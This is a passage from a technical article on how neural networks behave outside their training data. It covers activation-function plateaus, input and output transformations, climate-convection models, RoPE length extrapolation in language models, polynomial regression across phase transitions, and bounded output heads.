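# Building Robustness into Neural Networks: Input and Output Design, Constrained Architectures and Hybrid Models

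## What a network does where it has no training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. During training, an algorithm gradually changes these constants until the function's outputs closely match known answers. People use neural networks to forecast weather and river levels, read medical scans and generate text. The networks usually do well on inputs that resemble their training data. Their behaviour on other inputs depends heavily on design: the form of the inputs and outputs, which functions the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) can produce, and whether the network includes a known physical model.

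The basic part of a network is a unit, or neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. Units side by side form a layer, and layers that feed into one another form a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of network and a component of most others. Training changes the weights and biases but not the activation function.

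Three activation functions matter most here. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns zero for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1, and the sigmoid is a similar curve between 0 and 1. This flattening is called saturation.

Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, shows how much the choice of activation function can affect predictions beyond the training data. Soil under a new building sinks quickly at first and then more slowly. In Kumar's example, it has sunk 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) millimetres after t years. Kumar trained three networks, identical except for their activation function, on 20 readings from the first two years. All three fitted the readings to within about 2 to 3 mm. For year ten, when the soil has sunk 99.3 mm, the ReLU network predicted about 290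 mm and the tanh and sigmoid networks about 60 mm. The soil had already sunk 63 mm by the end of year two, so the tanh and sigmoid networks in effect predicted that it would sink no further.

The training range is the region of inputs that the training data cover. In this example it is the first two years, so a prediction for year ten is an extrapolation. With several inputs, the boundary is harder to draw. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) uses a box, counting an input as extrapolation if any feature lies above or below every value it took in training. A box misses new combinations of familiar values, which Kumar considers a real danger in earthquake engineering, where each soil and shaking measurement may look ordinary by itself.

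A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. But Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 input dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull, even on tasks where networks do well. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that most test points do fall inside the hull when it is computed from the activity of the last hidden layer, and that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than being inside the hull does. So the training range is fairly clear for a handful of physical variables, but more a matter of degree for images or text.

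### Three meanings of robustness

People use the word robustness for at least three properties, and a network can have one without the others.

Robustness, in its broadest sense, means staying accurate under changed conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute, defines it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, and adds that a system should also limit the harm it might do in an unexpected setting. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metric or threshold. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that nobody can test for robustness without first specifying which aspect of performance has to hold steady and against which changes.

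Stability is the narrower requirement that a small change in the input should produce only a small change in the output. It matters most when an attacker chooses the change.

The remaining meaning is that the network never violates a stated rule, for example that predicted rainfall is never negative. Whether this can be guaranteed depends heavily on how the designer imposes the rule. A designer can build the rule into the architecture so that it holds for every input (a hard constraint), or add a penalty for breaking it during training (a soft constraint). In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) repeat a point from earlier work on logical rules, that penalties cannot guarantee that predictions will obey the rule after training.

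A network can be stable and obey known constraints but still be inaccurate. One that predicts 50 mm of settlement for every input is perfectly stable and never leaves the range from 0 to 100 mm, but it is nearly always wrong. Kumar's ReLU network is a more realistic example. After year two, its predicted settlement only increases, which is correct because this soil never rebounds, but by year ten the prediction is off by a factor of almost three.

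### Straight lines and plateaus

Two units are enough to show where the 290 and the 60 come from. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 0, 1 and 2 this gives 0, 1 and 4, exactly as x² does, and in between it is never more than 0.25 off. One unit switches on at x = 0 and the other at x = 1. After that there is nothing left to switch, and f(x) = 3x − 2 for ever. Two tanh units can pass through the same three points:

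g(x) = 3.72 + 0.29·tanh(x) + 3.86·tanh(x − 2).

As x grows, both tanh terms approach 1 and the output approaches 3.72 + 0.29 + 3.86 = 7.87.

| x | x² | two ReLU units | two tanh units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 7.9 |

The same thing happens with many inputs. If the input moves outwards from the origin in a direction v, it equals tv with t growing, and a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b receives t(w·v) + b. If w·v is zero, the unit's output is constant. Otherwise the first term eventually becomes larger in magnitude than the bias, and from then on the total never changes sign. A ReLU unit then outputs either zero or a straight line in t. The next layer receives sums of these outputs, which are also straight lines, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn. Because the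 network has finitely many units, beyond some value of t none of them switches on or off again, and the network's output is a straight line whose slope can depend on v. With tanh instead of ReLU, every unit's output approaches a fixed value, and so does the network's.

*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that the output of a single-input tanh or sigmoid network approaches its plateau exponentially fast. The constants in the bound depend on the trained weights, so the proof does not guarantee that the plateau starts at the edge of the data or has a sensible height. Rocha and colleagues fitted a network with 64 sigmoid units to x² between −3 and 3. It levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target is 9 at both edges of that range.

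GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, is standard in the Transformer networks behind language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other, but a GELU network doesn't necessarily level off on either side, because two units with opposite input weights add up to a curve that grows like |x| in both directions. In Rocha and colleagues' trained example, 34 of 64 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. At x = 200 and x = −200, the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where x² is 40,000.

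Kang and colleagues found that, away from the training data, the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data, as Rocha and colleagues concede. Limited outputs and normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, help to explain this. Predictions that continue along a straight line without limit are mainly a problem for networks that lack such layers and predict an unlimited quantity from a few inputs. Many scientific and engineering problems involve predicting such a quantity from a few inputs.

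### What training adds

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that ReLU networks become nearly linear close enough to the training data for this to matter. To make the mathematics of training tractable, they study an idealised two-layer ReLU network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of its output approaches a constant, and the difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions almost as soon as the inputs left the training data.

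A ReLU network can be accurate far from its training data only if the target function is nearly linear along each ray from the origin. In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, but could extrapolate a sum of absolute values with suitable settings.

Even for a linear target, the training data must extend from the origin in every direction, as they do if they fill a box around it. If they do, the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. When Xu and colleagues kept some inputs positive, or held one input constant, the errors outside the data became much larger. Ordinary linear regression needs only enough independent points to determine its coefficients. A network needs more because it can also fit nonlinear functions, which the data have to rule out. Xu and colleagues connect this with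 spurious correlations. If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, for example, the training data are missing some directions.

Networks with other activation functions can also extrapolate when the target function resembles the activation. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh when the training range was wide enough, and two-layer networks with a quadratic activation extrapolated quadratics. Four-layer networks with the quadratic activation did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

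### Why the data leave the continuation open

Any function that fits the training data can be changed arbitrarily outside the training range and still fit equally well, so no amount of data from inside the range can show which continuation is right. This is a reason to doubt that a better training method, or a better way of choosing among trained networks, would find the right one.

Functions that could explain the data usually differ slightly inside the training range too, so the amount of data matters. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case and uses sin x and the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it as a running example. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two is 0.0016 from −π to π and about 230 from π to 3π. Both functions are smooth and easy to write down, so a general preference for smooth or simple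 functions does not determine which one to choose.

Their Proposition 1 takes two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. One of them generated n measurements, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Somebody applies a test to the data and names a candidate. Whatever the test, the smaller of its two success rates (one for each candidate being the true one) is at most

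Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01σ the argument is 31.6 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.158, and the bound is about 56%. A coin toss achieves 50%. The bound does not reach 95% until n is about 108,000.

The proof represents the n measurements as one point in n-dimensional space. Under each candidate, the noise spreads this point into a round cloud, and the centres of the two clouds are at most about √n·ε apart. No rule can beat choosing the nearer centre, which fails when the noise moves the point more than halfway towards the other centre. The bound also covers validation on held-out data from the same range, because that is a rule applied to these measurements.

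The result limits only the worse of the two success rates, since a test that always names the sine is right every time the sine is true. When √n·ε is much larger than σ, the bound rises to 100% and no longer limits even that rate. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that several of their low-noise demonstrations fall in that region. Enough data will distinguish two named candidates that differ inside the training range, but not candidates that agree exactly there, as in the elementary argument.

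Telling the candidates apart can take far fewer measurements just beyond the boundary than inside it. Aguilar and colleagues show that with n′ points in a strip past the edge, the best test is right with probability Φ(√n′·d / 2σ), where d is the root-mean-square gap between the candidates in the strip. If the gap grows from zero at a rate r, a strip of width w has d = rw/√3. If the candidates separate by one σ for each unit of x, 33 points spread evenly over one unit are enough for the test to be right 95% of the time, compared with the 108,000 needed inside the range. In Aguilar and colleagues' trial, validation on such a strip picked the right description of a sine wave in 300 of 300 attempts, while cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the original data) did so in 244.

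But points in the strip can only distinguish between candidate functions that differ there. Functions that diverge only further out still fit the data equally well, so in a sense the boundary has just moved. The method also requires that someone can collect the points.

### Networks and formulas

Physical laws often extrapolate well, and two recent papers try to explain why fitted networks do worse. Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute this to a lack of "structural variability", meaning that a network repeats one kind of building block, whereas the equations of physics can produce many kinds of behaviour. They prove that if all of a model's blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation, some smooth function fits the data closely but lies arbitrarily far from every function the model can produce. This theorem probably does not apply to neural networks, because they can approximate any continuous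 function on an interval and so do not meet its premise. Their plateau result supports their explanation better.

The evidence that adding together subnetworks of different depths improves extrapolation is suggestive at best. The method reduced the mean squared error in extrapolating a sine from 1.17 to 0.08, but raised it for a tanh target from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the gain shrank from 23% over the shortest forecast window to about 1% over the longest.

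Rocha and colleagues instead argue that a model extrapolates only when what it computes has the same structure as the process behind the data, and that a close fit is not enough. This is close to a truism, since a model that computes the right function is right everywhere, but it does predict when networks should succeed. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a ReLU network trained on data that includes the corner extrapolates the function with almost no error. The training data must also include every corner. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven.

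Formulas fitted to data can also be unreliable outside the training range. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, describe extreme predictions there as a known weakness of symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits the data. They tried to reduce the problem with artificial data, some of it generated by neural networks, and the benefit varied with the dataset. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) reports a similar problem with formulas fitted to a network's output. On one regression task, no formula was at once simple, accurate on familiar data and reliable on unfamiliar data. The form of the formula also depended on which operations the user had allowed. A physical law therefore helps because it is the right formula, which a formula fitted to data may not be.

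### Where the missing assumption can come from

If the data leave the continuation open, something else has to settle it, and a designer has several places to put that something.

One way to improve extrapolation is to change the inputs with a feature map, a fixed transformation applied before they reach the network. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how bodies move under gravity, and the networks did badly with unfamiliar masses and distances. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it left a nearly linear function to learn, and extrapolation improved.

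The designer can also transform the target with a label map, for instance by taking its logarithm, and undo the transformation after prediction. A bounded output stays within a fixed interval for any input.

A designer can also build the assumption into the architecture. The shortest distance to a node in a graph is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the shortest distance to that neighbour plus the length of the connecting edge. Xu and colleagues found that a network with the minimum built in extrapolated much better to unfamiliar graphs than one that summed over neighbours. The network with the built-in minimum only had to learn the addition, which is linear.

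Finally, a network can include a known model. In the settlement problem, a network could estimate the final depth and the rate from soil tests, and the exponential formula would then give the settlement curve. This is a hybrid model, and the formula is its analytical component.

These choices interact. Aguilar and colleagues treat the feature map, the label map and the type of model as a single decision, because the right input transformation can still fail with the wrong model. Each choice also requires correct knowledge of the problem. Xu and colleagues, for example, say that finding the right non-linearity takes expertise or a long search.

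That drawback is much of the argument for the opposing view, that the structure should come from broader data. Tamponi and colleagues list large and diverse datasets among the factors that help a system generalise. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a large amount of unlabelled data can teach a network useful non-linearities beyond the range of the labelled examples. They also suggest that it can give unfamiliar inputs an internal representation close to that of familiar ones, so that some extrapolation becomes interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about the last hidden layer is consistent with this explanation.

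Rocha and colleagues argue that neither more data nor greater scale will solve the problem. When they fitted x² with a small ReLU network of fixed size, increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the training range by a factor of about eight. The extra points mostly improved the placement of the corners, and the network's output beyond the last corner was still a straight line. But this experiment added points only within the same range, while advocates of broad data want to widen the range.

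Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many other time series. It continued a plain sine wave with an error of 8.9%, compared with 156% for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining had evidently supplied an assumption about how the series would continue. TimesFM also continued data from the ninth-degree polynomial as a sine wave, with an error of 99.8%.

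## The case for choosing inputs and outputs that carry over to new conditions

TimesFM continued the sine wave because pretraining had biased it towards waves. A designer who knows that a quantity repeats can build in the same assumption directly by changing the network's inputs. This can help because many extrapolation problems come from the choice of variables. A state of the atmosphere can lie outside the training range in one set of variables but well inside it in another, where the network only has to interpolate.

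The designer can combine a feature map φ for the inputs x with a label map ψ for the target y. The network h then learns to predict ψ(y) from φ(x), and the final prediction is ψ⁻¹(h(φ(x))).

### Folding a line into a circle

In their sine test, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network from scratch on x between −π and π, using five hidden layers of 256 tanh units. Between π and 3π, its error was 156% of the target's average size. When they trained the same network on the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x, that error fell to 0.3%. The two versions fitted equally well inside the training range.

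The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π give the same point. For example, the test input 3π/2 and the training input −π/2 both give (−1, 0). The test range is one full turn of the circle, so the training data already cover all of it.

The same map would help with any function that repeats every 2π, so the designer needs to know only the period, even though one of the two features in this example is the answer itself. But the period has to be right. On a related benchmark with several periodic inputs, a 10% error in the frequency raised the error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258, about half the 0.554 error of the network with no map. Inside the training range, the wrong frequency gave a slightly lower error than the right one, so the fit there did not reveal the mistake.

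Feature maps also work on pretrained models whose weights stay fixed. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had an error of 226.2% on the raw sine problem and 0.1% when the table contained sin x and cos x.

### Logarithms straighten a curve but do not bound it

Other useful maps leave the new inputs outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues generated noisy training data from y = x² for x between 1 and 2, then tested models on x between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log y = 2 log x. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN had an error of 85.4% on the logarithms, slightly worse than its 80.3% on the raw numbers.

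In logarithms, the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30. The test inputs are closer to the training inputs than before, but predicting for them still requires extrapolation. Linear regression continues its line with the same slope, which is correct here. TabPFN's predictions stay near the range of its example targets, which go up to about 4. Predicting 4 for the whole test range would give an error of 90%. An ordinary neural network did about as badly on the logarithms, with an error of 83.3%.

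So "turning extrapolation into interpolation" describes the sine example but not this one. A map that folds or bounds the inputs works with any model that interpolates well, but a map that only makes the target linear needs a model that extrapolates linearly.

The wrong choice of map can cause huge errors outside the training range. Between 1 and 2, the exponential 4^(x−1) differs from x² by only about 7.5%, and taking the logarithm of y but not of x turns it into a straight line. Linear regression in those coordinates therefore fits the x² data well in that range, but at x = 10 the exponential is 262,144 and x² is 100. Even when the exponential is the target, small errors grow quickly. An error of 0.02 in the slope of log y becomes an error of 17% in y after eight more units of x, and linear regression with the right maps still had an error of about 13%.

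The same contrast appears in astronomical data. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to a^1.5 / M^0.5, where a is its distance from the star and M is the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets closer to their star than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. A network trained on the raw distance and mass had an error of 79.0%. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, while a network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%. Astronomers often use this law to calculate a planet's distance from its period, so the test is better evidence about the models than about planets.

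Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient, because the model also has to suit them and the data have to cover the transformed space. On their periodic benchmark, d inputs needed roughly 4^d examples, which is 256 for four inputs and 65,536 for eight. The claim that correct features are necessary is harder to defend, since TimesFM continued the sine wave without a feature map. Aguilar and colleagues count pretraining as another way to supply the same assumption, but that makes the claim close to true by definition.

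### Convection in a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns that can be 100 km wide, much wider than a storm cloud. They therefore need a rule for how clouds and turbulence within a column heat and moisten the air at each level. A network can learn this rule from detailed simulations, but it is useful for climate projections only if it also works in a warmer climate. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection* that even networks that conserve energy and mass exactly fail after 4 K of warming.

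Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced three inputs with quantities whose distributions change little as the climate warms.

The most important of these inputs was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each kelvin of warming, so 8 K raises the limit by a factor of 1.07⁸, or about 1.72. Suppose the limit at some level is 10 grams in the cold climate, and the air there contains 8. In the warm climate the limit is 17.2 grams, and air at the same fraction of the limit contains 13.7, more than any value in the network's training data for that level. Relative humidity, the actual amount divided by the limit, is 80% in both cases.

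Temperature also shifts with warming, so the researchers replaced it with the buoyancy of an imaginary plume, which is how strongly near-surface air would float if it rose to each level without mixing. Buoyancy depends on the contrast between the plume and its surroundings. Both are warmer in a warmer climate, so buoyancy shifts less than temperature does.

The third input was the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries up from the surface. It is roughly proportional to the wind speed times the shortfall from saturation in the air near the surface. Dividing the flux by this shortfall leaves a quantity that depends mostly on wind. This works less well over land, where evaporation does not follow the same relationship.

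The hardest test used a simulated planet covered by ocean. The networks were trained on a climate 4 K colder than the reference and made predictions for one 4 K warmer. In the warm tropics, the mean squared error of the network with raw inputs was about ten times its error in the cold climate. Switching to relative humidity cut the error by a factor of 5 to 10 on its own. The other two changes reduced it further for most outputs, and the final error was within about 25% of the error of a network trained on raw inputs in the warm climate.

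Over the whole planet, the mean squared errors (in W² m⁻⁴) were:

| Trained in the cold climate | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |

Most of the increase in error from 169 to 422 comes from the warm climate being harder to predict, since even a network trained there had an error of about 360. Of the two raw models, the network had the lower error in the cold climate but by far the higher error in the warm one. Combining dropout (switching off random units during training) with normalisation is a general remedy for overfitting, but it increased the raw network's error in the warm climate to 3,225.

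The transformations helped less when the geography changed. For networks trained on the cold ocean planet and tested on a cold planet with continents, the error was 1,098 with raw inputs and 297 with transformed ones. But with raw inputs, dropout and normalisation reduced the error to 258, and linear regression had an error of 242. Combining the transformations with dropout and normalisation gave the lowest error, 224, which is only slightly better than linear regression.

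Even when Beucler and colleagues trained on both climates, so the warm one was no longer new to the networks, the transformed inputs gave lower errors in about 95% of cases. However, all of these tests compare predictions with stored simulations. Inside a running climate model, a network's errors would also affect its later inputs.

### Learning the representation

In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) trained a network to find such a transformation instead of designing it by hand. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each level into three numbers, and a decoder has to reconstruct the originals from them, so the encoder cannot simply discard information. For two of the three numbers, training also penalises any difference between their distributions in the original climate and in one 4 K warmer. The penalty is the earth mover's distance, which for single numbers is the average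 gap between matching entries after both samples are sorted. The third number has no such penalty, so it can hold information that differs between the climates. A second network predicts the effects of convection from the two matched numbers, and it is trained on examples of those effects from the original climate only.

CERA therefore needs temperatures and humidities from the warmer climate, which ordinary climate models can provide. It does not need data on convection in that climate, which would have to come from a computationally intensive high-resolution simulation.

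In the warmer climate, CERA explained 53% of the variance on average, compared with 46% for the hand-made inputs (relative humidity and plume buoyancy) and 26% for raw inputs. In the original climate, the figures were 75%, 72% and 72%. But when Liu and O'Gorman retrained the models to predict the same combined heating and moistening rates as the earlier study, CERA and the hand-made inputs did about equally well in the warmer climate, and the hand-made inputs gave the most consistent results across five training runs. CERA was weak near the surface in the tropics. It reproduced the frequency of rain above 300 mm a day but predicted too little rain between 40 and 300 mm, while the hand-made inputs predicted too little at almost every intensity.

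Matching the distributions does not guarantee that the same code leads to the same convection in both climates. If warming made nearly saturated air more common, for instance, forcing the distributions to agree would hide this change. Giving every input the same code would also satisfy the penalty perfectly, but the code would then be useless, so Liu and O'Gorman had to keep the penalty's weight low enough to prevent this. Relative humidity has an advantage because there is a physical reason to expect its relation to convection to persist.

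### Positions in a long text

The same problem arises in language models when a text is longer than those they were trained on. A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers compute two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. The match does not depend on word order, so designers usually add the tokens' positions as a further input and must choose how to represent them.

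The usual way to encode token positions is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates pair j of the token at position m by the angle mθⱼ. When the model compares tokens at positions m and n, their positions affect the result only through the difference (n − m)θⱼ. Each pair turns at its own speed θⱼ, and the fast pairs complete many turns within a training text, so longer distances produce angles that already occurred in training, as in the sine example. The slow pairs do not complete a turn. In a common configuration with 64 pairs, the slowest turns by 27° over 4,096 tokens and by 108° over 16,384, so training on the shorter texts does not cover the angles between 27° and 108°. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, count 18 such slow pairs out of 64.

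A model can fail abruptly on texts longer than those it was trained on. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens. A model with RoPE and ordinary attention retrieved a planted fact from every test text of that length but from none twice as long.

Position interpolation solves this by squeezing positions back into the trained range. If the text is four times the training length, the model divides every position by four. Neighbouring tokens are then only a quarter of a step apart, and *Out-of-Length Scene Text Recognition* (2026) describes this loss of local resolution as the trade-off for the longer range. A refinement called YaRN mostly rescales the slow pairs and makes attention more concentrated. *LeRoPE* (2026) calls this kind of rescaling the standard solution.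 In Hu and colleagues' test, YaRN restored retrieval to 99% at 16,000 tokens without retraining, but retrieval fell to 44% at 128,000. On a task that required following a chain of variable assignments, YaRN reached only 21% at 16,000 tokens, half the score at the training length.

YaRN also requires the length of the text in advance, and it can make the model worse on texts of ordinary length. Lévy and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Within the training length, YaRN raised the perplexity of billion-parameter models from about 17 to 19.

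Other encodings keep the slow pairs within the trained range from the start. HoPE does not rotate them. Lévy and colleagues' own method, DaRoPE, replaces the position in these pairs with a learned coordinate that a sigmoid keeps between zero and the training length. After training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, both had a perplexity of about 19 at positions 8,000 to 16,000, while the better of two RoPE versions exceeded 450. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) applies the folding idea more literally by reusing the same angles in each window of text, and reports stable behaviour beyond the training length.

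A model can infer positions from the training texts even when they are left out of its input. Hu and colleagues found that a model without position encoding held more and more information about absolute position as training went on. Over the same period, its average retrieval score at 128,000 tokens fell from 42% to 1%.

A model can also fail on longer texts when all the angles are familiar. In the same study, HoPE with ordinary attention found the planted fact in 75% of texts at 32,000 tokens and in none at 128,000. The number of tokens sharing the attention had gone beyond the training range. Suppose the relevant token's score is 10 higher than every other token's. Its share of the attention is then e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n − 1), which is 73% for n = 8,192 tokens but only 14% for 131,072. HoPE combined with an attention design that first selects a limited number of text blocks still succeeded 99% of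 the time at 512,000 tokens. Another design with a fixed limit on blocks failed at much shorter lengths, because it selected the wrong blocks more often as the texts grew.

### How much the designer has to know

All the hand-made maps encode something the designer knew beforehand, and a critic can fairly say that the designer did the hard part before training began. In the best cases, though, the designer needs to know much less than the relationship the network has to learn. For example, using relative humidity as an input requires knowing the physics of saturation but no theory of convection.

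Sometimes standardising the inputs works as well as correcting them with a physical model. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image classifier to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, was 0.998 on slides from those hospitals and 0.754 on slides from a hospital that stained them differently. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the AUC on the differently stained slides to 0.984, and standardising the colour channels of each image raised it to 0.987.

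A designer can also search for a suitable transformation. Beucler and colleagues recommend checking whether a variable's distribution stays the same across climates, then trying the transformation on a linear regression, which takes little computation, before training a network. But they ranked their own candidates using a simulation warmer than the training climate, so their search relied on some information about the new conditions. The search can also mislead, since transforming temperature seemed to do harm until they transformed humidity as well.

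Training does not reliably find the right map without help. In another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, the correct label depended only on a token's position within a repeating cycle. An encoding with the exact period had an average error of at most about 0.2% on unseen positions. All the others, including some with learnable frequencies, had errors between about 5.5% and 99%, even though some could have represented the right period.

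Using partial knowledge of a problem can give worse results than using none. On a benchmark with four interacting periodic inputs, transforming only some of them raised the error from 0.353 to between 0.503 and 0.599. The objection is therefore strongest when the designer understands only part of a problem and has no data near the new conditions with which to detect the mistake.

### Fixed features across a phase transition

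For some problems, it is enough to know that a quantity varies smoothly. Polynomial regression is linear regression on a fixed set of features, the powers and products of the inputs. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) tested whether polynomial regression could predict a physical system's behaviour on one side of a phase transition using only data from the other.

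One of their targets is the free energy of a magnet,

f(T, m) = (1 − 1.5/T)·m²/2 + (1.5/T)³·m⁴/12,

up to a constant, where T is temperature and m is magnetisation. The system settles at the m with the lowest free energy. Above T = 1.5 that is m = 0. Below it, the coefficient of m² is negative, and the curve has two valleys, one on each side of zero. The models learned from temperatures between 2 and 3, where there is only one valley. But the coefficient of m² already falls from 0.25 at T = 3 to 0.125 at T = 2, and a model that continues this trend through zero will predict the two valleys.

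Polynomial regression did so, as did Gaussian processes, which predict from a measure of similarity between inputs. The network did not. The average errors beyond the training range, as a percentage of the target's standard deviation, were:

| Target | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
| Mixing of two substances | 2.4 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Electron coupled to lattice vibrations | 3.5 | 2.3 | 39.5 |
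| Measured spectrum of a superconductor | 11.9 | 5.4 | 23.1 |
| Fluid heated from below | 11.2 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

Wei and colleagues tried four more neural designs on the magnet and the superconductor, and polynomial regression beat all of them on both. One design for the magnet had the m² and m⁴ terms built in and used a small network only to set their coefficients. Its error was 22.1%, but its coefficient of m² never crossed zero, so it never produced the two valleys.

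The heated fluid is an exception. On the side of the transition that the models had to predict, the fluid is still, and its temperature profile does not depend on the strength of the heating. The network's tanh units levelled off, so the network predicted almost no dependence, which was nearly right. However, its error in locating the transition was 10.8%, compared with 5.0% for the polynomial.

These results favour polynomials for targets that are smooth and have a simple form near the transition. Physical theory gives reasons to expect free energies to behave this way, and Wei and colleagues chose the polynomial's degree partly or wholly on physical grounds for three of the five targets. A polynomial would do very badly on the sine wave.

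Fixed features also make it possible to calculate in advance how much the error might grow. Suppose the difference between the truth and the prediction is a straight line, a + bx. Whatever a and b are, its mean square between 2 and 4 is at most about 29 times its mean square between −1 and 1. Wei and colleagues calculate the corresponding factor for their polynomials from the two regions, without any measurements from the unseen phase. The resulting limit held on all five targets, but it is guaranteed only if the difference is a polynomial of the chosen degree. They count the magnet as meeting this condition, but its formula contains 1/T, which no polynomial in T matches exactly. The guarantee therefore strictly covers none of the five targets, and the evidence for the limit is that it held when they checked.

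## The case for limiting how far an output can go

Feature maps and label maps help only if the designer knows something about how the target behaves outside the training range. It is often easier to know how large the answer could be. For example, a percentage cannot exceed 100, and a motor has a maximum safe voltage.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) describes a robot arm whose controller chooses voltages from camera images. If a scene is brighter than anything in the training data, the network might output an extreme voltage. Bounding the output keeps the voltage within a range the designer chose, though it may still be wrong. If the correct voltage is also in that range, the error cannot exceed the range's width.

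### Clipping, sigmoid heads and bins

In the settlement example, the ReLU network predicted that the soil would have sunk about 290 mm by year ten, but it had sunk 99.3 mm. Suppose an engineer knows that this soil cannot sink more than 100 mm.

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces any prediction above 100 with 100 and any below 0 with 0. The prediction of 290 becomes 100, which is almost exactly right. Clipping the output of a trained network doesn't change predictions that are already within the limits. Clipping during training can stall learning, because the clipped output is constant outside the limits. If the raw output is 130 and the correct answer is 60, the clipped prediction is 100, and it stays at 100 after a small change in the weights. The gradient is therefore zero, and the example contributes nothing to the weight update.

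A sigmoid head instead flattens smoothly, turning the raw output z into 100/(1 + e^(−z)). It predicts 50 mm at z = 0, 99 mm at z = 4.6 and 99.9 mm at z = 6.9, but never reaches exactly 100 mm. The slope falls from 25 mm per unit of z in the middle to about 1 at 99 mm and 0.1 at 99.9 mm. A network that predicts 99.9 mm when the correct value is 50 mm therefore learns very slowly if it minimises the squared error. Cross-entropy, a loss designed for probabilities, avoids this problem because its gradient with respect to z is the predicted fraction of the range minus the correct one, here 0.999 − 0.5. A tanh head behaves like a sigmoid head, since tanh(z) is the sigmoid of 2z stretched to run from −1 to 1.

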